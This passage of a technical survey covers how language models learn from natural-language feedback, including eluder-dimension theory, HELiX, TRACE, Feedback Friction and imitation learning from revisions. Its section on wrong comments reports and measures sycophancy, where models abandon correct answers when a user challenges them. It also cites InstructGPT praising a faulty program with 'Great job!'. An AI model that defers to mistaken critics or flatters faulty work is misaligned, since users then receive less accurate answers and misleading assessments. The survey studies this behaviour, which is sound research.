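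The agent reasons about hypotheses. A hypothesis $\eta$ is a text that describes the problem in enough detail to determine the reward $r_\eta(a)$ of every action $a$ and the feedback that action receives. In the guessing game, a hypothesis is one possible code together with the rules for commenting on guesses.

The theorems assume that the true hypothesis is among those the agent considers, and that the agent can work out the rewards that follow from any hypothesis. The agent also needs a verifier, a function $\ell(a, o, \eta)$ that returns 0 if feedback $o$ on action $a$ is consistent with hypothesis $\eta$ and a penalty of up to 1 if it is not. The feedback must also be unbiased, meaning that no other hypothesis has a lower average penalty than the true one. Some comments can be wrong, and the verifier can score some incorrectly, as long as the errors don't systematically favour a false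 hypothesis.

The transfer eluder dimension measures how long an agent can keep receiving feedback and still be unsure about rewards. An action $a$ is $\epsilon$-dependent on earlier actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$ if, for every pair of hypotheses $\eta$ and $\eta'$,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( \mathbb{E}_{o \sim f_{\eta'}(a_i)}\big[\ell(a_i, o, \eta)\big] - \ell^{\min}_{\eta'}(a_i) \Big) \le \epsilon^2 \quad \text{implies} \quad |r_\eta(a) - r_{\eta'}(a)| \le \epsilon$$

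Here $f_{\eta'}(a_i)$ is the distribution of feedback on $a_i$ if $\eta'$ is true, and $\ell^{\min}_{\eta'}(a_i)$ is the lowest average penalty that any hypothesis then receives. So if $a$ depends on the earlier actions, any two hypotheses that feedback on those actions can't separate must nearly agree on the reward of $a$. The dimension is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which no action depends on those before it, for some threshold of at least $\epsilon$. A small dimension means a few comments are enough to determine the rewards. Russo and Van Roy introduced the original eluder dimension in 2013 for agents that do observe rewards.

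Xu, Nie and colleagues work out the dimension for a chain of $L$ reasoning steps with $|S|$ options at each step, where only a completely correct chain earns a reward. The five-digit code is such a chain, with $L = 5$ and $|S| = 10$.

| Feedback on a wrong attempt | Order of the transfer eluder dimension | Most guesses needed for the code |
|---|---|---|
| Only that it is wrong | $\lvert S\rvert^L$ | 100,000 |
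| Position of the first error | $\lvert S\rvert L$ | 46 |
| Position and correction of the first error | $L$ | 6 |
| The complete solution | Constant | 2 |

Locating the error removes the exponential growth, and correcting it also removes the dependence on the number of options.

The general result from Xu, Nie and colleagues covers feedback that separates hypotheses with different rewards at least as well as the rewards themselves do. For such feedback, the transfer eluder dimension is no larger than the eluder dimension for learning from rewards, once the penalty is suitably scaled. By this measure, a comment that includes the information in a score never makes learning harder than it would be from the score alone. The result compares comments with scores and doesn't extend to preference labels. Xu, Nie and colleagues classify comparisons as feedback that doesn't separate rewards in this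 way, since knowing that one answer is better doesn't show how good either one is.

Their algorithm, HELiX, learns by eliminating hypotheses. In each round it takes these steps:

1. Discard every hypothesis whose average penalty so far is clearly above the lowest.
2. If some action is best under all remaining hypotheses, choose it.
3. Otherwise, find the remaining hypothesis that promises the highest reward and choose the best action under it.

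In the guessing game, a comment on 00000 that marks only the third digit as right leaves 6,561 possible codes, whereas a bare "wrong" leaves 99,999. The optimism in the third step is useful either way, because the action brings a high reward or the feedback on it helps to eliminate the hypothesis that led to it.

With $d$ for the transfer eluder dimension and $N$ for the number of hypotheses that the verifier can tell apart at a fine resolution, the regret of HELiX over $T$ rounds is at most of order

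$$T^{3/4} \, (\log N)^{1/4} \, \sqrt{d}$$

up to logarithmic factors. This grows more slowly than $T$, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. If the verifier makes a systematic error of size $\Delta$, the bound keeps an additional loss per round of order $\sqrt{\Delta}$, and more feedback does not remove it.

The dimension gives only an upper bound on difficulty. If each comment names the best action but reveals nothing about the other actions' rewards, the dimension can be infinite even though the agent needs only one comment. HELiX handles this case because its second step requires agreement on the best action, not on every reward.

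In practice, no agent can list all hypotheses. Xu, Nie and colleagues therefore had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write several lines of thought as hypotheses, propose an action for each, and score every action under every hypothesis. This version earned more reward in Battleship and Minesweeper than prompting the model for a single line of thought. The proof does not cover this version, because the sampled hypotheses may all be false. The model's weights did not change, so the experiment tests learning within a conversation, not training.

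Tayal and colleagues write in their 2026 survey that learning from verbal feedback lacks formal guarantees, and that it is unclear when such feedback improves sample efficiency. HELiX is an exception, but the statement is fair for methods that train a model on comments, because gradient descent doesn't work by eliminating hypotheses from an explicit list. They suggest using rate-distortion theory, which deals with the loss from compressing a signal, to work out how much of the information in a critique remains after it is reduced to a score.

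### The value of naming a requirement

A comment can contradict the learner's current idea of what the user wants, or name a requirement the learner has missed. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (Li, Jiang and Li, 2026) analyzes these two effects separately. In its setting, a user has $K$ hidden requirements from a list of $H$ candidates. The paper's algorithm, TRACE, adds one candidate at a time and tests it by producing outputs that satisfy it. The proven bound on the number of candidates to test grows with $H$ if feedback can only contradict candidates, but with $K/p$ if comments name a missing requirement with probability $p$ and the named requirements are always real.

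They measured the difference in a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with three hidden requirements. As the number of candidates grew from 9 to 60, the average number that TRACE tested rose from 9 to 51 when the feedback didn't name the requirement, and from 4 to 18 when it did. With 60 candidates, TRACE succeeded in 74% of games without names and 99% with them. Naming the requirement reduced the search by a factor of two to four, which is useful but far smaller than the exponential gap in the reasoning example.

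### How much good feedback models take up

The theory assumes that the agent draws the right conclusion from each comment. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how far language models do this when the comments are close to ideal. A solver model answered a question, and if the answer was wrong, GPT-4.1 mini wrote a comment on the mistake. GPT-4.1 mini had the correct answer and, for some tasks, a worked solution. A filter masked the final answer if the comment gave it away. The solver then tried again, for up to ten rounds, with all its earlier attempts and the comments on them in its prompt. The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was tested with and without extended thinking. The nine tasks included competition mathematics, science questions, trivia and long multiplication.

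Accuracy usually rose quickly in the first two to four rounds and then levelled off below the target, the accuracy of an ideal solver that fully uses the feedback. The best solvers ended 15% to 25% below the target on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and 3% to 8% below it on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. AIME has only 30 problems, so its gap is roughly five to seven problems.

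Detailed comments helped Llama 4 Maverick eventually solve 73.3% of the AIME problems, compared with 46.7% when it was told only that its answer was wrong. On GPQA, it reached 96.5% with comments and 85.9% without. GPQA questions have four options, so a solver that crossed off each rejected option would be right by the fourth attempt. On other multiple-choice tests, Jiang and colleagues saw models keep returning to the one or two options they had chosen at first.

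To find out why problems remained unsolved, the researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini classify the failures of the two Claude solvers on four tasks. o4-mini attributed 62.8% to 100% of the failures to the solver not using clear and accurate feedback, and at most 30.8% to poor feedback. Human annotators agreed with its classifications 96% of the time. On trivia questions, some of the failures to use feedback probably occurred because the solver had never learned the fact it needed and the feedback withheld the answer.

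Jiang and colleagues reduced the solver's resistance to feedback but could not eliminate it. Sampling more randomly in each round helped little. Drawing 25 answers and discarding those that had already failed worked better, but accuracy stayed below the target. The solver's confidence, the familiarity of the topic and the number of reasoning steps did not explain the resistance, and different models kept failing on different questions.

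Newer models still repeat themselves. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gave models the score of each attempt at problems from FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics benchmark. The models reached a correct answer in 64.7% of runs, but 30.3% of runs ended because the model kept submitting similar answers. This experiment used scores, not comments, so it shows only that models can persist in an answer after it has been scored as wrong.

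Training can make a model better at using comments. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook et al., 2026) used reinforcement learning to train Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve mathematics problems in dialogue with a teacher model that had the solutions. The model earned a reward if it reached the correct answer within a limited number of turns. It also became better at using a teacher's comments on linguistic puzzles, where its accuracy rose from 42% to 56%. Ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers left puzzle accuracy at about 42%. The gain on programming problems was smaller, from 33% to 37%.

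Very small models may not benefit from a comment. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) compared kinds of feedback for code models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, on tasks the models had failed. No kind of feedback worked better than sampling the same number of new programs without feedback. Scheurer and colleagues also found in 2023 that a model's ability to use feedback depends on its size.

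A model can also interpret a comment correctly but fail to act on it. Li and colleagues tested TRACE on travel planning with two language models. With Qwen3-4B, TRACE identified all of the user's requirements in 84% of cases, but only 16% of the final plans passed every check. With the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it identified all of them in 86% of cases, and 90% of the plans passed.

### When the comment is wrong

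A model that adopted every comment would have done well in *Feedback Friction*, where the critic knew the answer, but it would abandon correct answers if the critic were mistaken. Deferring to users who are wrong is called sycophancy, and researchers usually measure it by questioning a model's correct answers and counting how many it gives up.

*Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) also measured how often the same challenge leads a model to correct a wrong answer. Four open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions, and a user replied to every answer, right or wrong: "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" On the general-knowledge test MMLU, Qwen3-4B with up to 1,024 tokens for its reply gave up 13.6% of its right answers and corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones, which raised its accuracy by 5.7 percentage points. With only 96 tokens, it corrected 12.3% of its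 wrong answers, and the challenge did not improve its accuracy. Part of the apparent conflict between stubbornness and sycophancy therefore comes from giving models too few tokens to reason.

Whether such challenges help overall depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If $a$ is its initial accuracy, $c$ the share of wrong answers it corrects and $k$ the share of right answers it gives up, then accuracy changes by

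$$\Delta = (1 - a)\,c - a\,k$$

which is positive only if $a < c/(c + k)$. For Qwen3-4B with long replies on MMLU, the break-even point is an accuracy of 76%. A model that was right 90% of the time and reacted in the same way would lose about 8 points. Real critics don't challenge answers at random, of course. With these rates, challenges help as long as more than about 24% of the challenged answers are really wrong.

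Other models react far less selectively. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) reports that chemistry models gave up 22% to 32% of their correct answers when told they were wrong, but corrected only about 6% of their wrong ones. The damage was greatest after preference optimisation. By Lee's formula, challenging every answer would help such a model only if no more than about a fifth of its initial answers were right.

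Preference training is probably not the only cause of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which base models with three to four billion parameters abandoned about half their answers when challenged without any argument, and another in which this tendency grew mainly during preference training. Instructions against sycophancy have also had mixed results. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026), one such instruction raised a Qwen model's share of correct answers by up to 7.2 points, but an instruction not to change answers without a reason had no measurable effect on Lee's Qwen3-4B.

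Most of these challenges contain no reasons. Reasons can make a wrong comment more harmful, because the detail that makes a correct comment informative can also make a wrong one more convincing. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) presented models with wrong answers to probability exercises, justified in three different ways. By far the most disruptive justification was a wrong solution that another model had produced while genuinely trying to solve the exercise.

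Checking a comment before relying on it can protect a learner from false information. On a film recommendation task, Li and colleagues compared TRACE, which tests each requirement named in a comment over several rounds, with methods that accept the requirement immediately. TRACE succeeded in 90% of cases, and the best of the other methods in 23%. When the researchers replaced half of the requirements with false ones, the success rates fell to 60% and 8%. The checking depended on a reliable way to detect contradictions, and it used up feedback. TRACE succeeded in 73% of cases with at most 20 recommendations per user, and in 86% with at most 60.

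If a model sycophantically revises a correct answer to satisfy a mistaken critic, training on the revision can make the error persist beyond that conversation. Tayal and colleagues warn that models trained with critiques in their prompts may learn to follow critiques indiscriminately. Klissarov and colleagues ask whether their training could encourage sycophancy, because it is meant to make the model more responsive to comments. Their teacher had the correct solution, so training gave the student little incentive to learn when to disagree.

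### What the argument needs

For comments to reduce the number of samples a model needs, they must first be informative, and that depends on the model. A comment on a fault the model could have found by itself adds little, however detailed it is. The unaided revisions in Scheurer and colleagues' study suggest that models can often find their own faults on easy tasks. The model must also be able to use the comment, which includes making the change and recognising when the comment is wrong.

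For training, what the model learns from feedback must also apply to other prompts. The guessing game leaves this condition out, since knowing one code doesn't help in finding the next. The formal analysis also has the agent face the same problem again, so it ranks a complete solution above every other kind of feedback, because the agent only has to repeat it. Xu, Nie and colleagues extend their analysis to situations that change from round to round, but one hypothesis still has to govern all of them, so that feedback on one is evidence about the others.

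A model is rarely trained on the same prompt twice, so a comment that states a general requirement may teach it more than a complete solution to one prompt. The comment loses this advantage if the model is trained only to reproduce the corrected answer.

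## Imitating revisions made from human comments

Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF) fine-tunes a policy on revisions that a model has written from human comments. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022) first tried it with 100 comments on summaries. A year later, Scheurer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 5,000 comments, and Chen and colleagues applied the method to programs. *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2024) then brought the two studies together under one derivation.

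These experiments used models that are now several generations old, but ILF still matters because later work keeps parts of its loop and uses it as a baseline.

### The loop for one faulty program

ILF needs a policy, a model that revises answers and a selector that chooses among the revisions. The program that should add up the three lowest positive numbers in a list would pass through the loop as follows:

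1. The policy answers. In Chen and colleagues' study this was CodeGen-Mono, an open code model with 6.1 billion parameters, which wrote 30 programs for each task. The loop continued only for tasks on which all 30 failed. Here, one of the failures is the program that ignores the sign of the numbers.
2. A person comments. Annotators saw up to ten failed programs, chose one that looked easy to repair, and wrote one to four sentences on what was wrong and how to fix it. They could name variables but not write out whole lines of code. For this program, the comment asks for negatives and 0 to be left out.
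3. The revising model writes several revisions, with the task, the faulty program and the comment in its prompt. One revision might remove every number that is not positive, another might remove only the negative ones, and a third might change nothing important.
4. The selector picks a revision. For programs, the tests do this job: any revision that passes all of them qualifies, and a random draw decides between those that qualify.
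5. The policy trains on the task description and the selected revision. The faulty program and the comment are no longer in the prompt.

Because of the last step, users don't have to supply a comment later. The selector is the weak point. If no test includes a zero, the revision that removes only negative numbers also passes, and the policy may learn the mistake the comment warned against. Summaries have no tests, so the selector is a language model that judges whether a revision follows the comment.

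### From an ideal policy to ordinary fine-tuning

The derivation of ILF begins with an ideal policy. If $R(x, y)$ measures the quality of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the target distribution is

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta R(x, y)\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(\beta R(x, y')\big)}$$

Better answers are more probable, and a larger $\beta$ increases their advantage. If $R$ is 1 for a program that passes its tests and 0 for one that fails, $\beta = 2$ makes each passing program about 7.4 times as probable as each failing one. (In the RLHF objective, $\beta$ has the opposite effect, since a larger value there gives the reward less influence.)

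Training should bring the policy $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights, close to this target:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^*(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

This is the direction of KL divergence that suits imitation. Written out, the divergence is the sum of $p^* \log p^*$ over all answers minus the sum of $p^* \log \pi_\theta$. Only the second sum depends on the weights, so the loss to minimise is

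$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x} \sum_{y} p^*(y \mid x) \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

This is the loss of supervised fine-tuning on answers drawn from the target. But nobody can draw from the target, because that would require scoring every possible answer.

Importance sampling is a standard way around this problem. It draws answers $y^{1}, \dots, y^{N}$ from another distribution $q$, called the proposal, and corrects for the difference with weights:

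$$\sum_{y} p^*(y \mid x) \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \log \pi_\theta(y^{i} \mid x), \qquad w_i = \frac{p^*(y^{i} \mid x)}{q(y^{i} \mid x)}$$

An answer that comes up twice as often under the proposal as under the target gets a weight of one half. The estimate is correct on average for any proposal that can produce all the answers, but it is very noisy unless the proposal resembles the target. In ILF, the proposal is the process of answering, commenting and revising:

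$$q(y_1 \mid x) = \sum_{y_0, f} \pi_\theta(y_0 \mid x) \; p(f \mid x, y_0) \; \pi_{\text{rev}}(y_1 \mid x, y_0, f)$$

The policy writes a first answer $y_0$, a person writes a comment $f$ on it, and the revising model $\pi_{\text{rev}}$ writes a revision $y_1$. In this derivation, a human comment helps by moving the proposal towards good answers, so fewer samples are enough. For programs, the process also discards first answers that pass the tests and revisions that fail them.

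ILF makes this practical with three simplifications. First, it assumes that $q$ is the same for all the sampled revisions, because calculating $q$ would require the probability of a person writing each possible comment. Each weight is then proportional to $\exp(\beta R)$, and dividing by the sum over the $N$ revisions makes the weights add up to 1.

For summaries, ILF also replaces the unknown quality $R(x, y_1)$ with the selector's estimate of whether the revision follows the comment. Finally, it lets $\beta$ go to infinity. If two revisions score 0.9 and 0.8, their weights are 0.52 and 0.48 at $\beta = 1$, but at $\beta = 100$ the better one has more than 99.99% of the weight. In the limit only the best revision $y_1^*$ counts:

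$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) \approx -\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_1^* \mid x)\big]$$

This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with one revision per prompt as the demonstration.

### What the simplifications cost

Assuming a constant proposal changes what the policy learns. Suppose two programs are equally good, but the revising model writes one nine times as often as the other. Constant weights leave this imbalance, which correct weights would cancel, in the training data. With many revisions per prompt, the policy approaches a distribution proportional to $q(y \mid x) \exp(\beta R(x, y))$, the revising model's distribution shifted towards high-scoring answers. Scheurer and colleagues also derive this form a second way, by treating ILF as Bayesian inference.

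This may improve on the stated target. With a pass/fail reward, $p^*$ gives an unreadable program the same probability as a clear one if both pass. The penalised RLHF objective also has a solution of this form, with the reference model in place of $q$. But if the revising model tends to introduce a fault and the selector misses it, the fault carries over to the policy.

When revisions are scored by whether they follow the comment, a mistaken comment produces a bad demonstration with a high score. Chen and colleagues avoided this by checking every comment by hand and keeping only the correct ones, which requires more expert work.

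Letting $\beta$ go to infinity discards data. ILF is meant to teach a variety of good answers, but it trains on only one per prompt. In the program experiment, about 19% of revisions passed the tests, or roughly six of the 30 written for an average task, and training used one of them. Training also leaves out the failed revisions and the faulty original, although a model could learn from them what to avoid. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) treat this form of training as a special case of a more general objective and find that versions which also learn from failures outperform it.

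### Which models could follow a comment

ILF works only if the revising model does what the comment asks. Scheurer and colleagues tested whether GPT-3 models could do this, using a task that a program can mark. They generated sentences containing up to ten insults and the words "nice person", and asked the models to remove one to three specific insults and leave the rest unchanged. A revision counted as correct only if it matched the expected sentence exactly.

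The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the 6.7-billion-parameter model and 1.2% for the smallest. Fine-tuning on instructions made little difference: the largest instruction-following version scored 35.8%. Scheurer and colleagues concluded that only the largest models could use comments, and used only those models in their summary experiments.

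That conclusion soon needed qualifying. CodeGen-Mono, which is smaller than the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, also revised poorly when Chen and colleagues prompted it with one worked example, with 2% of its revisions passing the tests. After fine-tuning on 44 examples, each with a faulty program, a comment and a corrected program, 19% passed. By 2025, the size threshold seen in the models of 2022 no longer applied, and CH-Wang and colleagues could use an ordinary eight-billion-parameter Llama model to rewrite its own long answers without special training for the task.

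### Choosing among the revisions

In the 2022 study, Scheurer and colleagues generated 20 revisions per comment and chose the one most similar to the comment. They measured similarity with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The method worked because the researchers had written the comments themselves and often described what the ideal summary would contain. When 31 hired annotators wrote the comments, the method did no better than chance, with evaluators preferring its choice to a random revision 48.3% of the time.

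For the larger study, Scheurer and colleagues asked the instruction-following GPT-3 model whether each of five revisions incorporated the comment. They scored each revision by dividing the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". Win rates over random choice ranged from 50% to 58% across five wordings of the question. Averaging the scores from the five wordings gave a win rate of 56%, with a standard error of 3 points, so the selector was only modestly better than chance. A reward model trained on 5,000 preference labels reached 63.3% as a selector, about as good as always choosing the longest revision.

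Even this weak selector improved the training data. Evaluators preferred the selected revisions to the original summaries 69.1% of the time, compared with 63.9% for randomly chosen revisions. Crowdworkers also checked whether each revision fixed the main problem named in the comment:

| Summary | Fixes the main problem named in the comment |
|---|---|
| Revision written without the comment | 30.8% |
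| Revision written with the comment, chosen at random | 49.6% |
| Revision written with the comment, chosen by the selector | 57.4% |
| Summary written by the annotator | 74.0% |

If the training revisions were similar to these, more than two fifths of them lacked what the annotator had asked for, so the policy could hardly learn it from those revisions.

### Summaries of Reddit posts

In a 2022 study, researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on revisions made from 100 human comments, then compared its summaries of Reddit posts with those that users had attached to their own posts. The researchers judged the summaries themselves and preferred the model's 51% of the time. GPT-3 fine-tuned on unrevised summaries scored 44%, but the test covered only 100 posts and the standard error was 5 points, so even the lead over this model was uncertain.

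For the 2023 study, Scheurer and colleagues paid annotators to write new reference summaries, which evaluators preferred to the Reddit users' own summaries 72% of the time. The annotators also compared two model-written summaries of each post and commented on the most important shortcoming of a third summary. Independent evaluators then ranked the outputs of each method on 698 new posts.

Against this stronger reference, ILF gained very little from 100 comments. Its summaries won 19.6% of comparisons, the same share as those of a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on the unrevised summaries. The instruction-following model that wrote the unrevised summaries won 22.5% without further training. ILF improved with 1,000 comments and again with 5,000. Scheurer and colleagues ran two evaluations with 5,000 comments, but the win rates from the two are not directly comparable because evaluators ranked different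 sets of summaries in each.

| Method, trained on 5,000 posts | Wins against human summaries, first evaluation | Second evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following GPT-3 without further training | 22.5% | Not included |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on unrevised summaries | 27.3% | Not included |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on human summaries | 28.9% | 35.4% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on revisions (ILF) | 31.3% | 36.0% |
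| Best of 64 summaries, chosen by a reward model | Higher than all of the above | 45.1% |
| ILF, then best of 64 chosen by the reward model | Not included | 50.8% |

Scheurer and colleagues emphasise that ILF outperformed fine-tuning on human summaries, but the standard error of each win rate is just under 2 points, so ILF's leads of 2.4 and 0.6 points are weak evidence of a difference. Even about equal results are surprising, because the human summaries were clearly better texts, beating the unrevised summaries 83% of the time, compared with 69% for the selected revisions. However, the annotators wrote an ideal summary almost as quickly as a comment, so on this task ILF saved little human time compared with demonstrations.

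A likely reason for the equal result is that the revisions were easier to imitate, since GPT-3 assigned them a higher probability than the human summaries even before fine-tuning. But fine-tuning on revisions moved GPT-3 about twice as far from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, as fine-tuning on human summaries did. Scheurer and colleagues had expected it to move GPT-3 less, so this result complicates the explanation.

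The comments' own contribution is harder to isolate because ILF's 4-point lead over fine-tuning on unrevised summaries also includes the effects of the selector and of the model's ability to improve a summary unaided. Fine-tuning another model on revisions written without comments would have separated these effects, but the study did not include this comparison.

Preference labels worked better than comments. Using a 13-billion-parameter reward model to choose the best of 64 summaries from the instruction-following model beat ILF at all three dataset sizes. With 100 labels, the reward model predicted human preferences only 53% of the time, so the lead over ILF at that size probably came mostly from the instruction-following model, which was already better than the fine-tuned ones. With 5,000 labels, the reward model's accuracy was 73%, and choosing among the 64 summaries became useful in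 itself.

The best results came from combining comments and labels. When the reward model chose among 64 summaries from the ILF model, evaluators preferred the result to human summaries 50.8% of the time, with a standard error of 1.9 points. Scheurer and colleagues infer that the model learns different things from comments and labels. That is plausible, but this method also used more human feedback, with 5,000 comments in addition to 5,000 labels. They also did not use the reward model to choose among summaries from the GPT-3 model fine-tuned on human summaries, which might have improved as much.

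### Repairing Python programs

Experiments on programs are cleaner because tests replace human evaluators. Chen and colleagues divided their 974 Python tasks into three parts. They kept tasks 11 to 110 for the final test. They trained the revising model on 44 of tasks 111 to 310, then had it write revisions for 128 of the remaining tasks. It solved 78 of the 128, and they trained the policy on one passing revision for each solved task.

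They measured success with pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ programs passes all the tests. If $c$ of $n$ sampled programs are correct, the estimate for a task is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With 3 correct programs out of 30, pass@1 is 10% and pass@10 is 72%. Pass@1 matters more to a user who wants one working program.

| Training data for CodeGen-Mono | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
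|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 59% |
| Reference solutions supplied with the tasks | 22% | 63% |
| Programs corrected by the annotators | 33% | 68% |
| Human comments, revisions by the fine-tuned CodeGen-Mono (ILF) | 36% | 68% |
| Human comments, revisions by GPT-3.5 | 34% | 68% |
| Human comments, revisions by GPT-4 | 32% | 65% |
| Comments and revisions by InstructGPT, one example in the prompt | 19% | 55% |
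| Comments and revisions by InstructGPT, two examples in the prompt | 25% | 59% |

ILF raised pass@1 by 10 points with only 78 training programs, whereas training on the reference solutions for the same tasks lowered it by 4 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that the reference solutions were too unlike what CodeGen-Mono would write, since more of them than of the revisions had a very low probability under the model. The revisions start from the model's own attempts, so they are closer to its usual output and fix mistakes that it makes.

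ILF's lead of 3 points over the annotators' corrected programs is less convincing, because there were only 100 test tasks and the two methods tied on pass@10. It is safer to conclude that a model working from comments can replace people who repair programs, with little or no loss. Chen and colleagues did not report separately how long comments and repairs took, so it is unclear how much human time this saves.

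The rows for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 come from Chen and colleagues' 2024 article. They show that the method does not need a specially trained revising model, or the 44 corrected programs used to train it. A stronger revising model brought no further gain, perhaps because its programs were less like CodeGen-Mono's own, although the differences are again small.

### Whether the comments made the difference

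Before any fine-tuning, the pass@10 of CodeGen-Mono's revisions fell from 13.8% to 4.0% when Chen and colleagues replaced the comments on each program with comments on other programs. The model was clearly using the comments. The size of the drop is harder to interpret, because an unrelated comment can mislead a model as well as fail to help it. A run with no comments would have separated the two effects.

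Chen and colleagues also tested whether a model could write the comments, using InstructGPT for both the comments and the revisions. The resulting policies did no better than the untrained one. Increasing the number of tasks from 50 to 200 helped a little, but not enough to match ILF with human comments.

Reading 50 comments from each source suggested why. Human comments addressed 1.8 bugs on average and InstructGPT's addressed 1.1. In about 14% of its comments, InstructGPT said nothing needed correcting, although every program was faulty, and another 8% were irrelevant. One task was to count the letters whose position in a string matches their position in the alphabet. The faulty program counted capital letters instead, and InstructGPT commented "Great job!" The human annotator explained that the program never compared the positions and described how to compare them.

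Since InstructGPT also wrote the revisions, its poor result doesn't come from the comments alone. Its revisions were often correct even when its comments were wrong. The later run with GPT-3.5 is a better guide because a general-purpose model revised programs from human comments. The policy in that run reached 34%. But GPT-3.5 was newer than this version of InstructGPT, so part of the improvement may come from better revising. Chen and colleagues expected the gap between human-written and model-written comments to narrow as models improved.

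The more bugs a comment addressed, the less often the revision passed the tests. Programs with several bugs are harder to repair anyway, so the longer comments may not be the cause. Chen and colleagues suggested splitting such comments and applying one part at a time. CH-Wang and colleagues later did something similar with marked passages.

### Repeating the loop

ILF is meant to run in rounds, with people commenting on the improved policy's answers each time. Scheurer and colleagues tried up to three rounds of 100 comments each. After two rounds, evaluators preferred the model's summaries 53.2% of the time over those of a model that had continued training on 100 more revisions from the first round. That advantage disappeared against models trained in one go on the same total number of first-round revisions, with two rounds winning 49.4% of comparisons and three rounds winning 50.9%.

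The revisions from later rounds may still have been better. When Scheurer and colleagues pooled the revisions from all three rounds and trained GPT-3 on them from scratch, it won 55.6% of comparisons with a model trained on 300 first-round revisions. They suspect that training round by round made the model forget what it had learned earlier. Pooling only two rounds did not help, so the evidence for repeating the loop is mixed. Each round also needs new human comments, whereas a reward model, once trained on human labels, can score any number of new answers.

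None of these experiments trained the policy on the comments themselves. Scheurer and colleagues also trained GPT-3 to write a comment on a summary and then the revision, hoping that criticising the summary first would improve the revision. The resulting summaries won only 26.1% of comparisons with human-written ones, 10 percentage points less than those from ordinary ILF. They attribute this to the greater difficulty of learning both tasks, and think that a larger dataset or better training settings might change the result.

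## Training a model to critique and revise answers

Jin, Mehri and colleagues (2023) had more success than Scheurer and colleagues in training a model to write comments as well as revisions. *Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language* describes their method, Critique and Revise (CnR), which fine-tunes a model on answers together with people's criticisms and rewrites of them. Unlike a policy trained with ILF, the trained model can criticise and revise answers by itself, including those of other models.

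### A thousand criticised answers

The Amazon researchers started with 1,000 prompts for tasks such as summarising, answering questions, brainstorming and rewriting. Each prompt had one answer written by a person and three written by language models, and they picked one of the four at random. About a quarter of the chosen answers were therefore good human ones, and most of the others were weaker.

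Annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5, listed its positive and negative aspects and wrote a revision. They had to identify the flawed sentences or phrases and explain why they were flawed. They could not write generic remarks such as "the response is flawed" or use wording such as "in my opinion". The revision had to reflect every point in the critique and make no other changes. A second annotator reviewed every record and corrected it where necessary.

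One record contains a question about why hydrogen peroxide comes in coloured bottles. The original answer explains only that the chemical, like many others, perishes over time, especially in light and heat. The annotator gave it 4 out of 5, praised the information about light and asked for more on the importance of proper storage. The revision explains that dark brown bottles keep out ultraviolet light. It adds that people use hydrogen peroxide as a disinfectant, an antiseptic and a bleach, and that it can lose its effect if they store it badly.

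This record doesn't quite follow the rules. The original answer's main fault is that it never mentions the bottles, and the critique doesn't mention this. The revision fixes the fault anyway, so a model trained on the record learns something from the revision that isn't in the critique.

### Three training formats

Jin and colleagues arranged the same records in three ways:

- prompt, then revision
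- prompt, original answer, then revision
- prompt, original answer, critique, then revision

In each format, they trained the model to predict every token of the record. With $x$ for the prompt, $y_0$ for the original answer, $f$ for the critique (including the score) and $y_1$ for the revision, the loss for one record in the full format is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_0 \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(f \mid x, y_0) - \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x, y_0, f)$$

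Developers often exclude the prompt and other given text from the loss, which here would leave only the last one or two terms. Keeping all four terms lets one model answer a prompt, criticise a given answer, or revise an answer using someone else's critique. However, the second term trains the model to imitate the original answers, most of which came from weak models.

To compare the formats, the researchers had the trained models answer 486 prompts. The model trained on the full format wrote a first answer, a critique and a revision, and the judges saw only the revision. Five crowdworkers judged each pair of answers, and a pair counted only if at least three of them agreed. GPT-4 separately judged each pair in both orders. A tie counted as half a win.

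| Comparison | Win rate, human judges | Win rate, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original answer and revision, against revision only | 58.5% | 68.8% |
| Full format, against revision only | 64.0% | 70.0% |
| Full format, against original answer and revision | 54.0% | 56.9% |

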